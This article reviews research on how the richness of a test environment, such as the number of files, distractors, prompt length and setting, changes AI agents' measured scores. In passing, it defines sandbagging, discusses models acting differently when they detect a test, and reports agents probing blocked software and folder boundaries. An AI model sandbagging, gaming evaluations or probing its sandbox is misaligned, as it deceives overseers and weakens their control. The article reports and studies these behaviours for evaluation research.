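# How the richness of a test environment changes what AI models appear able to do

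## What the question means, and how surroundings can change a score

People who build, buy or regulate AI models rely on test scores to learn what the models can do. A score depends on both the model and the surroundings of the task, which include the files and systems the model can reach, the wording of the instructions, the tools and computing time available, and any hints that the task is a test. Whoever builds the test chooses these surroundings, sometimes without much thought. Some researchers now change them on purpose to see how much the scores change.

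An AI agent (a language model that works through a job in many steps, using software tools) might be asked to draft a document for a pharmaceutical company under two conditions. In the first, it receives nine files that an expert picked out for the job. In the second, it receives every file that an employee in that post could open, perhaps as many as 775, with no indication of which are useful. The model, the task and the marking scheme stay the same. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind, in which agents scored lower with the full set of files.

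Such a drop could have several causes. The agent may draft just as well as before but have never opened a file it needed. It may have opened the right file and then lost track of the task among all the others. Or the nine-file score may have overstated the agent's ability, because the expert had already done the hard part. The two scores alone are consistent with all three explanations, which lead to quite different opinions of the model.

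A context effect is a change in score caused by the surroundings while the model and task stay fixed. A model-by-context interaction occurs when this effect is larger for one model than for another, so that the gap between them widens or their order reverses. The interaction matters more to a buyer choosing between two models, because a drop that affects both equally does not change the choice.

### Capability and propensity

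A model's capability is what it can do on a kind of task when it has a fair chance and tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a similar definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, who say that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", though it is hard to say what trying means for a language model. Requiring reliable success rules out lucky guesses, and requiring the model to try means that a failure counts against its capability only if it was really attempting the task. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, would score lower without being less capable.

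Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has several options. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) explains why testers can't measure it the way they measure capability. More capability never hurts on a task that calls for it, whereas a tendency can make the result worse if it is too strong or too weak. One of the paper's examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5, so the middle one is best. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the chance at $500, though either may be able to calculate the averages.

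Propensities are also easy to shift. The measuring procedure in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) relies on this. The tester uses system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to move a model along a scale from −3 to +3.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that testers confuse propensity with ability when some situations are harder than others, and that many propensity tests consist of "what would you do" questions with nothing at stake. Many of the best-known experiments in realistic settings test conduct, such as whether a model breaks a rule when it has the chance. If a model behaves worse in a lifelike office than in a bare prompt, the result shows a difference in propensity, but not whether the model can do more or less in the office.

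### Elicitation and the harness

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, computing time and extra training to bring out what a model can do. Under-elicitation occurs when these methods are inadequate and the model scores below its capability.

A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it step by step. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which sets the tasks, records the steps and grades the results. It adds that testing an agent means testing the model and its harness together. Two laboratories can run the same model on the same tasks and get different scores because one has a better agent harness.

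Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) conclude in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the capability applies only to the configuration they tested. They audited the academic literature from 2022 to early 2026 and found that this omission was normal. Some models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through intermediate steps before answering. Among full-text papers on these models, only 21.2% disclosed whether the mode was on.

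### What makes an environment rich

A rich environment is a test setting that contains much of what a real workplace does, such as many files, systems, people and a history, most of it irrelevant to the task. A sparse environment contains little beyond the task and what an agent needs to solve it. Environments can fall anywhere between these extremes, and they vary in at least five ways, each of which a tester could change independently.

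Material that a task does not need is usually called a distractor. The total amount of material and the share made up of distractors usually rise together, but they don't have to. A 400-page court case has almost no distractors if every page bears on the verdict. A two-paragraph prompt is much shorter, but half of it is a distractor if one paragraph is about something else. When an expert cuts 775 files down to nine, both the amount and the share change. The selection also gives the agent a clue, because it can assume that most of the nine files matter.

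Instructions can be complete or incomplete in a setting of any size. Anthropic describes a flaw found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. If a task's instructions require a script but don't specify where to save it, and the grading code checks only one location, an agent can write a good script and still fail.

An environment is interactive if something in it responds to the agent. In τ-Bench, which simulates retail support and airline booking, a second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to draw out what the customer wants. Hua and Lian kept their company static, so nobody edited a file or sent a message while the agent worked. Vague instructions should be less of a problem for an agent that can ask questions. But such an agent can also go wrong in more ways, because an early mistake can change the state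 of the system it has to work with later.

The last property is realism, or how closely the test resembles actual use, which can vary independently of the others. For example, a single-line request copied from a real customer's message is entirely real even though it is sparse, while a simulated company with thousands of machine-written files can still look staged.

Most comparisons between a "toy" test and a "realistic" one change several of these features at once. They can show that the surroundings affect the score, but attributing the effect to any one feature requires a further experiment.

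### The most a model could do, and what it will do

An official deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs to know the most it could do. The tester should then give the model every advantage, since a determined user would look for the same ones. For this reason, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says tests should reach the upper limit of a model's abilities. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, advised testers to use the highest-performing version of a model and its scaffold, then sort the remaining failures. "Spurious" bottlenecks are easy to fix and don't truly limit what the model can do, while "real" ones have no obvious fix. The sorting is a matter of judgement, and METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that testers can underestimate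 a model by overlooking an easy fix or overestimate it by dismissing a real limitation as spurious.

A firm considering an agent for its paperwork wants to know instead what the agent will do on an ordinary day. The right test for the firm uses its usual working conditions, with vague requests, untidy folders, default settings and a single attempt. Propensity matters here as well as capability, because an agent that can check its sources but seldom does will produce much the same work as one that can't.

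The choice between these purposes can change the reported score even when the runs are identical. Anthropic describes two ways of counting success over *k* attempts. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all of them do. If an agent has a 75% chance of succeeding on each of three independent attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%. Pass@*k* is the relevant measure for an attacker who can retry until something works, while pass^*k* is more relevant to a company whose customers expect the right answer every time.

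Companies that sign the EU's AI Code of Practice must match their elicitation to both the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use, according to the summary of Appendix 3.2 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A single test set-up will rarely meet both requirements.

A sparse test environment can overstate or understate what a model could do in a richer one. An intruder in a company's network has to find the valuable server among hundreds of unimportant ones, so a sparse test that starts the agent at the right machine will overstate what it could do in an attack. But a rich environment may contain a manual that lets the agent do better than it ever did in the sparse version. Whether a sparse test leaves out something important depends largely on what the tester counts as part of the task. Hua and Lian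 treat finding evidence as an ability that real work requires and that a test leaves out when an expert selects the files. For someone who only wants to know how well a model drafts, the same search interferes with the measurement.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists have argued over this sort of problem for decades. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge a speaker has, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but slips and says "I swimmed yesterday".

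Firestone focuses mainly on how researchers tell a slip from a gap in knowledge. They remove the suspected obstacle and test again, and he wants machines to be tested just as fairly. Babies drop their toys as though they had no idea that things fall. When psychologists replaced the toys with puppet shows, which need no control of the hands, infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they did expect things to fall. The method can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, but the obstacle might have been their vocal tracts, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language instead. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

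Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, redefine competence and performance without relying on a notion of knowledge. Competence is the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance is how closely behaviour meets that standard. They argue that language model researchers are quicker to doubt that a good score reflects competence than that a bad score reflects a lack of it. Their best example involves sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at making subjects and verbs agree across such clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When he put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better,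 including on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

Average human scores can also depend on who takes the test and under what conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving the visual puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, warns that different pay, stricter time pressure or a broader pool of participants might have changed its average scores.

The phrase "ideal conditions" is the weak point here, because a tester who keeps adding help will eventually do the task for the model. Millière and Rathkopf's test is whether the demand that causes the failure is conceptually independent of the ability in question. This works well for grammar, where the ability to keep verbs in agreement plainly differs from the ability to answer questions about grammar. The test is harder to apply to office work, as the dispute over search has already suggested.

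### Five mechanisms and what each predicts

In a large file store, an agent has to find the relevant files before it can use them. It opens more files and takes more steps, and on some runs it stops before reading what a correct answer requires. Harder search therefore lowers scores in rich settings. Researchers can check for this by recording evidence access, meaning whether the agent read the necessary material rather than just seeing the file's name in a list. If search is the cause, evidence access should fall along with the score, and the gap between rich and sparse settings should close among runs in which the agent read the evidence. Hua and Lian report roughly this pattern. The comparison among those runs could be biased, though, because the evidence an agent finds in a crowded store may belong to the easier questions. Models that search well should also lose less than models that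 search badly, which would appear as an interaction between search ability and richness.

Distraction also lowers scores in rich settings, but it shows up differently in the results. The agent has the right passage, but the surrounding text still leads it to a wrong answer. The score gap should therefore remain among runs that reached the evidence, and it should appear when a tester keeps the needed passage in the prompt and adds only distractors. Hua and Lian cite studies by Shi, Liu, Hsieh and their respective colleagues in which extra text lowered performance in this way. Those studies used synthetic distractors, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to ordinary office clutter.

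A rich setting can also raise scores by supplying information that the sparse version lacks. Whoever prepares a sparse environment has to guess what the agent will need, and even experts can guess wrong. One of the two experts in *WorkWorlds* at first left out an excerpt that every marking criterion for one task depended on, though a check caught the omission before the runs began. If missing information is the cause, the rich setting should raise scores only on particular tasks, and adding the missing item to the sparse version should close the gap. Lampinen's worked examples also supplied information, by showing the models what kind of answer the test required. Extra information can also make a score misleading. For example, last year's finished report, left in a shared folder by mistake, would raise the score of an agent that could not have written it.

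Tools and computing time can move the score either way. A rich environment often comes with a search function or a way to run code, which helps the agent. It also gives the agent more to read, which lowers the score when steps or minutes are limited. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute that turned on a missing tool. Language models did well on puzzles in which they had to continue a pattern of letters, then did worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting the positions of letters, which models do poorly unless they can run code. Letting the models run code would help test the two explanations, because most of the deficit should disappear if Webb and colleagues are right. A tester can check the effect of a limit on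 computing time in a similar way, by raising the limit in both the rich and the sparse setting and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

Small handicaps of this kind can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine aspects of a test set-up each independently preserve 90% of a model's performance, only 39% remains. They admit that assuming independence is a simplification, because one aspect can make up for another.

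The last mechanism is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A tidy folder of nine relevant files is unusual in real work, so a model might take it for a test more readily than it would a cluttered company drive. A model that sandbags when it detects a test should score higher on capability in the rich, convincing setting, while one that tries harder when tested should score lower there. A model that behaves better when tested should misbehave more often in the convincing setting, with its capability scores unchanged. In each case the effect should depend on realism and have little to do with the amount of material, so a huge but obviously artificial company would produce the same behaviour as a bare prompt. The EU code's demand that companies minimise "model deception" during evaluation reflects a similar concern.

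Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same run. An agent in a full file store may lose marks by missing one document and regain them by finding another that the expert forgot. Its scores in the two environments could then be equal, even though the surroundings had changed almost everything about how it worked. A study can detect this by logging what the agent opened and read, but not from the final score alone.

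## Experiments that change the working environment and keep the task

A context effect is easiest to see when the same model attempts the same task in two environments that differ only in what they contain. Few researchers have tried this with realistic office work, partly because the office environment has to be built first. Hua and Lian made this comparison for *WorkWorlds*. They also logged which documents the agents read, which provides some evidence about why the score dropped, as well as how far.

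### A company built before its tasks

Hua and Lian built a company first, whereas test builders usually write a task and then gather the files it needs. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical firm, which they call PharmaCo, from historical records that a real firm had donated, and rewrote the records so that none matched a real product or person. An agent in PharmaCo takes the place of a particular employee on a particular date and can open whatever that employee could have opened. In some posts, the agent can open 775 files, nearly all of them irrelevant to any one task.

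Two experts with more than ten years in the industry turned real events from the company's history into eight tasks, such as auditing a supplier's change or assessing a product's shelf life. The tasks had 72 marking criteria in total. Each expert also chose a set of files for every task, as the builder of an ordinary test would, but could not summarise, rename or reorganise them. The median set held nine files, about 1% of the total for the posts with 775 files.

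Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted every task eight times, four times with the employee's full files and twice with each expert's set, for a total of 192 runs. The instructions, marking scheme and computing budget stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol graded most of the criteria without being told which environment the work came from, and human experts agreed with 93.8% of the 240 grades they checked. GPT-5.6 Sol might grade its own work too generously, but that bias should largely cancel out in comparisons of the same agent across environments.

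The agents met 68.0% of the criteria with the full files and 76.7% with the experts' sets. The estimate of this 8.7-point difference is imprecise because it comes from only eight tasks (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6 points). Evidence access differed more, rising from 72.8% with the full files to 90.4% with the experts' sets. Hua and Lian counted evidence as accessed only if the agent read every document in at least one set that was sufficient for the criterion.

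Agents searched more when they had more to search. With the full files, they read 28.6 files and records per run, compared with 15.2 with an expert's set, and they first reached sufficient evidence after 12.1 tool calls rather than 7.8. The extra searching compensated for only part of the difference in access.

### How much of the gap search explains

An agent can meet a criterion after reading the evidence or, less often, without reading it. The overall pass rate is therefore a weighted average:

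pass rate = access × pass rate with evidence + (1 − access) × pass rate without it

Hua and Lian published the counts needed to fill in this formula. Each environment produced 864 graded criteria. The logs showed whether the agent had read the evidence for all but 22 criteria when it had the full files, and for all but 16 when it had the experts' sets.

| | Full files | Experts' sets |
|---|---|---|
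| Read the evidence, passed | 517 | 634 |
| Read the evidence, failed | 97 | 133 |
| Did not read it, passed | 53 | 18 |
| Did not read it, failed | 175 | 63 |

With the full files, agents read the evidence for 614 of 842 criteria (72.92%). They passed 84.20% of those and 23.25% of the rest, so the formula gives 0.7292 × 0.8420 + 0.2708 × 0.2325, or 67.7%. With the experts' sets, agents read the evidence for 90.45% of criteria and passed 82.66% of those and 22.22% of the rest, which gives 76.9%. These totals differ slightly from the headline figures because Hua and Lian adjusted those figures statistically and the table omits the unclear cases.

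Agents passed criteria whose evidence they had read about equally often in both environments, and the same was true of criteria whose evidence they hadn't read. The environments differed in how many criteria fell into each group. If the full-file agents had kept their own two pass rates but found the evidence as often as agents with the experts' sets, they would have scored 0.9045 × 0.8420 + 0.0955 × 0.2325, or 78.4%, slightly above the 76.9% that agents with the experts' sets actually scored. Conversely, giving agents with the experts' sets the lower access rate reduces their score to 66.3%, close to the full-file result.

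This is what the search explanation predicts, and it counts against distraction as the main cause.

The calculation can't prove the point, because access to the evidence wasn't randomized, and evidence that is hard to find may also be hard to use. Suppose that when agents with the experts' sets found evidence the full-file agents missed, they passed only 60% of the criteria that depended on it. Their overall pass rate with evidence was 82.7%, so they must have passed about 88% of the criteria whose evidence both groups found. The full-file agents passed 84% of those same criteria, so clutter would have lowered their pass rate by four points even where they had read everything necessary, and the similar averages would have hidden this drop. A better test would leave all 775 files in place and show the agent the required documents at the start of a random half of the runs.

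The results for individual agents also fit the search explanation only loosely, since the agent whose access improved most did not have the largest gain in pass rate.

Other studies have found that agents often fail at the search stage. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) divides wrong answers into those where the agent never reached the key evidence and those where it did. The first kind was more common in five of the six agents, and the paper attributes it to the agents' queries rather than the search engine. The grader rejected some answers of the second kind for their formatting, not for errors in reasoning.

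Having to search lowers people's scores too. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well at answering questions from a document collection when both used the same keyword search tool. People who were given the right documents scored roughly 17 or 18 points above the best agents. Since people had no clear lead over Gemini when both had to search, most of that gap probably comes from not having to search. Search was not the model's only weakness, because retrieval and comprehension each accounted for 43% of its failures on the questions that only people got right.

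*τ-Knowledge* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that access is all that matters. Its agents normally search a company's knowledge base while helping a customer. When the testers instead put the entire knowledge base into the prompt, which included the necessary text and a great deal of other text, the best models still passed only about 12% of the tasks. However, having a document in the prompt is a weaker condition than the one Hua and Lian recorded, in which agents had chosen to open the document.

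It is also unclear whether the full-file agents were unable to find the missing evidence or stopped looking too soon. Hua and Lian set no limit on tool calls. Each attempt had 30 or 60 minutes, depending on the task, and only three of 205 attempts ran out of time. The full-file agents made an average of 34.1 tool calls before handing in their work. If an instruction to keep searching would have led them to the evidence, part of the 8.7-point gap reflects a tendency to stop early, and the 68.0% understates what the agents can do. The 68.0% would still be the relevant figure for a firm that plans to use the agents with default settings.

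### When the expert's choice is the problem

In one of the eight tasks, validation defense, the agents did better with the full files. They met 78.7% of the criteria with the full files and 65.7% with the experts' sets, and they did worse with each expert's set. Search can't explain the difference, because access was 78.5% in both environments. Agents that had read the evidence passed 92.9% of the time with the full files and 78.6% with the experts' sets.

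Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that would have helped the agents understand the evidence, which would be an example of the missing-information mechanism. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not add those records to the smaller sets to see whether the score recovered. The result could also be due to chance, because it comes from 12 runs in each environment and is one of eight task comparisons. Without validation defense, the pooled advantage of the experts' sets rises from 8.7 to 11.8 points.

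Swapping one expert's set for the other's on the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average (95% interval 4.2 to 9.2). Hua and Lian note that this is about a third of the gap between the best and worst agents. They recommend that benchmark builders report how they chose their files and, if possible, test a second person's choice.

Some of the 6.6 points must be due to chance. In three tasks the experts had picked exactly the same files, and one of these, shelf-life assessment, had the largest difference of all. Agents scored 66.7% with the first expert's set and 80.0% when they repeated the task with the second's, though both sets contained the same seven files. Each percentage is based on 30 graded criteria, so the 13.3-point gap amounts to four criteria. Chance also raises any average that ignores the direction of the differences, because positive and negative errors can't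 cancel out. The choice of expert may well matter, but this experiment can't show how much.

The main result is limited because it comes from one static company in an industry known for long documents. It also compares only two file counts, about nine and several hundred, which leaves open whether scores fall steadily as files are added or drop once the agent can no longer read everything. Hua and Lian spent roughly $18,000, most of it on the experts' time, which helps explain why such experiments are rare.

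### Larger and less predictable environments

Generating the environment by computer takes less work and lets testers try many sizes. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) used 15 tasks involving services such as email, calendars and spreadsheets. It kept each task's instructions fixed while increasing the information in the environment from about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 256,000. Each model attempted 75 versions at every size.

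Every model did much worse in the largest environments. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks at the smallest size and 14.7% at the largest, while GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% to 21.3%. Their order reversed between 96,000 and 128,000 tokens.

These drops are much larger than the one in PharmaCo, but they don't isolate the effect of clutter, because the amount of necessary work also grew. In one task, the agent has to find a student's final exams in emails and course pages and list them in a spreadsheet. More courses mean more distractions but also more exams to list, and the whole result must be correct to pass. An agent that handles each exam correctly 98% of the time would get a list of ten exams entirely right about 82% of the time, but a list of a hundred only about 13% of the time, even if its surroundings had no effect on it.

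The models' memory limits contributed too. Claude could hold 200,000 tokens at once and GPT-5.2 400,000. When the material exceeded a model's limit, the harness cut the earliest part, and the agent had to look that information up again. One pattern in the logs does resemble the PharmaCo result. For most models, the number of tool calls stopped rising once the environment reached 96,000 tokens, so the agents inspected a smaller share of it as it grew further. Zeng and colleagues describe this as insufficient exploration.

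*Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) comes closer to holding the task constant. It keeps each task's goals and completion conditions but makes information harder to reach and adds dependencies between resources. In tests of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 105 tasks, these changes increased the work needed to carry out a task. The agent was limited to 50 turns, so any fall in success could reflect that limit as well as the difficulty.

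Events can also make a test environment busier, even when it contains few files. The platform described in *ARE* (2025) simulates a set of apps and adds events while the agent works, such as new emails or new products in a shop, without changing the correct solution. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark that runs on this platform, reports scores at four levels of disturbance. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 31.2 with no disturbance, 35.0 at the low level, 23.8 at the medium level and 8.1 at the high level. The small rise at the low level is probably chance. The later fall is too large to dismiss, but the levels combine random events with tool errors. The published scores don't separate the effect of distractors, such as unexpected emails, from the effect of failed tools, which can prevent the agent from doing the job.

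*AssetOpsBench* (2025) changed only the number of distractions. Its main agent handles industrial maintenance by assigning work to specialised agents, and the testers added ten irrelevant or unhelpful agents, including one that only repeated its input. Over 99 scenarios, GPT-4.1's task completion score fell from 52 to 48 and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 46 to 48. Two other models declined more, and one improved on all three measures. With 99 scenarios, differences of two to four points could easily be due to chance, so these results are weak evidence that distractors hurt some models and help others. The models are also well behind current ones.

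The agent framework a model runs in may matter as much as the model itself. In *DuMateBench*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 200 tasks from real users' sessions on a commercial agent platform and ran them in environments with distracting files, missing software and unreliable networks. They combined five agent frameworks with four language models and found that how well an agent coped with these conditions depended on both. A model's score in a cluttered workspace may therefore be a poor guide to how it performs in another company's product, which may use a different framework.

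### Richer surroundings that help, or make no difference

The richer environments in the experiments so far mostly gave the agent more to get through, but a richer environment can also give it better ways to work. *Omni-Workspace* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 380 tasks that each required information from several files. With a workspace, the model could inspect and process the files as it worked and reuse intermediate results. Without one, it received the contents of every file in the first request and could not go back to the files afterwards. The model scored 55.62 with the workspace and 33.43 without it.

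The sparse condition withheld no information, so the 22-point difference comes from what the model could do with the files. The difference was larger for tasks whose files depended strongly on one another (23.29 points against 18.25) and for tasks that reused intermediate work (25.56 against 20.94). This result is compatible with Hua and Lian's, because their agents had working files in both environments and only the number of files changed. The comparison provides evidence about capability, but it covers only one model.

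More background may add nothing if the agent already has what it needs. Programmers often put a context file in a code repository to tell agents about its structure and conventions. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) varied how two agents received this material across 17 real programming tasks and found no measurable change in correctness over 288 runs. The agents usually failed because they lacked the skill to write the code, which the file couldn't supply. But the experiment could only rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 points, so it would not have detected an effect the size of the one in PharmaCo.

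Unneeded features are another kind of clutter. In *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used simulated phone apps, which an agent operates by looking at the screen and tapping. They pruned the apps by disabling functions that a task did not need, such as the stopwatch when the task was to set an alarm. They then trained one copy of a small model in the full apps and another in the pruned apps, and tested both copies in both versions.

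This crossed design separates the effect of the test environment from that of training. On the tasks that pruning had changed, the copy trained in the full apps succeeded 101 times out of 183 in the full version and 104 times in the pruned one. The copy trained in the pruned apps succeeded 102 times in the full version and 98 times in the pruned one. Testing in the pruned version therefore gave three more successes for the first copy and four fewer for the second. Four results also changed on control tasks where pruning had altered nothing, so differences this small are probably noise.

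This is evidence about capability, because the agents had explicit tasks and the testers checked whether they completed them. But the change was mild. Pruning reduced the number of visible controls on nine sample screens from 126 to 113 and left all the data in place. Removing one clock function from a phone is a much smaller change than replacing a company's shared drive with a folder of nine files.

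Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in training, where the surroundings had a larger effect. When tested in the full apps, the copy trained with pruned functions succeeded on 56.13% of all test tasks, compared with 51.61% for the copy trained with everything. Removing unrelated records during training instead lowered success, to 47.96% at the most severe level, partly because those agents had practised on short lists and then met long ones. Training changes the model, so these are differences in capability between models, not context effects on one model.

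### A change of scenery

Two equally rich environments can also differ in theme. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to make characters believe certain things without talking to them. For example, Olivia must end up believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The agent can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. The study set each of 120 goals in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception, changing the rooms and objects but not the logic. Six models attempted all 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each.

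GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks that required a false belief, compared with about 55% for people. Across models, the odds of success at the wedding were 0.73 times those in the government building, which would lower a 50% success rate to 42%. The hotel was somewhat easier than the government building. The models' pass rates varied more between settings than people's did, so Slater and colleagues conclude that models are more sensitive to context.

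The evidence for that comparison is thin. On false-belief tasks, the variance of GPT-5's pass rate across the five settings was 0.0017, against 0.0005 for people. Each setting had about 88 such tasks. If each attempt independently had an 80% chance of success, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0018. The same goals recurred in each setting, so the attempts weren't fully independent and chance should produce somewhat less variance than that, but much of GPT-5's apparent sensitivity could still be noise. People also worked with a drag-and-drop picture of the rooms, while the models used text commands.

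The experiment measures capability, since the goals were explicit and the agents either achieved them or failed. It doesn't test the effect of richness, but it shows that changing the setting can alter scores slightly. A researcher who compares a sparse hotel setting with a rich hospital setting therefore can't attribute a difference of a few points to richness.

Slater and colleagues also presented each problem as questions about a finished story, which required no action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 355 of the 440 false-belief problems in this form, but only 209 when it had to bring the beliefs about. GPT-5 solved 338 in question form and 350 when it had to act. Having to act greatly lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and made no clear difference to GPT-5's, so the two models would have looked nearly equal if they had been tested only with questions.

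### What agents do when nobody gives them a task

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, compared environments that differ sharply in richness, but most of their results concern conduct. They built four public-service workplaces, including a hospital planning its ward staffing and a city allocating a budget. Each contained records, procedures and unresolved problems that an attentive employee might notice. The sparse environment was a nearly empty set of folders from Kozachek's earlier work. Ten models, many of them small or old, worked in both kinds of environment under instructions such as "Do what you want" and "You have no assigned task".

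The agents wrote something or set themselves a task in 18.7% of runs in the workplaces and 16.0% in the empty folders, a difference that could be due to chance. Individual models changed much more, but their shifts largely cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 10.7% to 32.2% and Qwen2.5-7B from 0% to 18.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49.3% to 33.9%. The average shift, ignoring direction, was 7.5 points, about twice what random variation would usually produce. The models ranked similarly by output in both environments, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean an identical order).

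These results don't show that Claude Sonnet 4 became more able in a hospital or that Llama became less able. An empty file and a useful report both count as success, and 37% of the workplace runs that left a file left only boilerplate. Inactivity is also hard to interpret, because an agent that reads the hospital's records and waits for instructions may be behaving sensibly. Agents said they needed an instruction in 32.4% of the workplace runs, compared with 1.2% of the empty-folder runs, and the software gave them no way to ask for one.

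The richer setting also reduced what Kozachek and Srivastava call boundary probing, which ranges from trying blocked software to looking for ways out of the permitted folders. It fell from 0.87 to 0.34 turns per run. This is a difference in propensity, and it is sensitive to wording. Rewording the instruction in the empty folders reduced one model's rate from about three turns per run to almost none.

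One part of the study comes closer to measuring capability. When told to write a short summary of the files in the directory, agents completed the job in 83.7% of the workplace runs and 64.8% of the runs in the empty folders, and they took 37% fewer turns in the workplace runs. The richer environment appears to have helped. But summarising a hospital's records is a different job from summarising a nearly empty folder, even with the same instruction, and a run counted as complete if the agent produced a file. In half of the workplace runs with this instruction, the agent never opened the records it was supposed to summarise.

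## Experiments that change how much the prompt says

Changing a prompt takes far less work than building a company like PharmaCo, and researchers have done it in three ways. Adding irrelevant text keeps everything the model needs but gives it more to read. Removing text takes away guidance, which the model must then find elsewhere or do without. Restating a bare problem as a realistic situation keeps the answer the same, but the model has to identify the underlying problem. All three change the prompt's length, so simply comparing long and short prompts can mix up their effects.

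The effect of misleading advice also needs to be separated from the effect of irrelevant text. *XYEval* (2026) uses SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports that coding agents try to resolve. Many reports include the writer's guess about the cause, such as a variable that might be empty. The test replaces that guess with a wrong one instead of adding a second, so the agent doesn't receive conflicting suggestions. A lower score would show that the agent followed bad advice, not that having more to read hurt its performance.

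### Irrelevant text and length alone

This line of research began with Shi and colleagues (2023), who found that irrelevant text can impair a model's reasoning, and Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that models often overlook facts in the middle of a long prompt. Either result could mean that the models failed to retrieve the facts they needed. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the information for a short problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. In separate runs, they tested retrieval by asking the models to copy out the information and the question, and accepted only an exact match.

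Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly when essays made the prompt longest, the same number as without the essays. Its accuracy in answering the problems still fell by 24.2%.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In one item, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 equals x2 + 46, and the model has to find x3. One model answered 146 without the padding but failed when 25,000 spaces came before the final question. It correctly worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that x2 was unknown and did not solve for x3.

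Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 86.1% to 66.5% for Llama and from 64.5% to 49.4% for Mistral-7B, another small model. Only the distance between the information and the question had changed. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when the spaces came first and the information was right next to the question.

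A lower score in these capability experiments need not mean that the model has lost the ability. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the relevant information and then solve the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, this raised its score on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%, so with the long prompt, the model had not fully used an ability it still had. The result also weakens the claim of "perfect retrieval", since a model that can copy a passage when told to may not go back to it when solving a problem.

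Larger models did better. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on the mathematics problems, 3.1 on coding and 1.0 on the multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics. Claude's score fell 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but its reported scores for two unrelated tasks are identical at every length, which looks like a transcription error. Du and colleagues did not run the copying test on any of these commercial models, partly because the models sometimes refused to recite long inputs. All of the models are at least a generation old. Once the newer agents in *WorkWorlds* had read the evidence, they did about as well with hundreds of extra files as without them, so length alone may matter less than it used to.

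### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers also add text to prompts deliberately, through context files such as AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 public repositories contain. The small trial in the previous section found no measurable effect on correctness. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial, testing four agents on 300 SWE-bench tasks from popular repositories and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written such files. Each agent attempted each task without a context file and with a model-generated one. On the new tasks, the agents also worked with the developers' own files.

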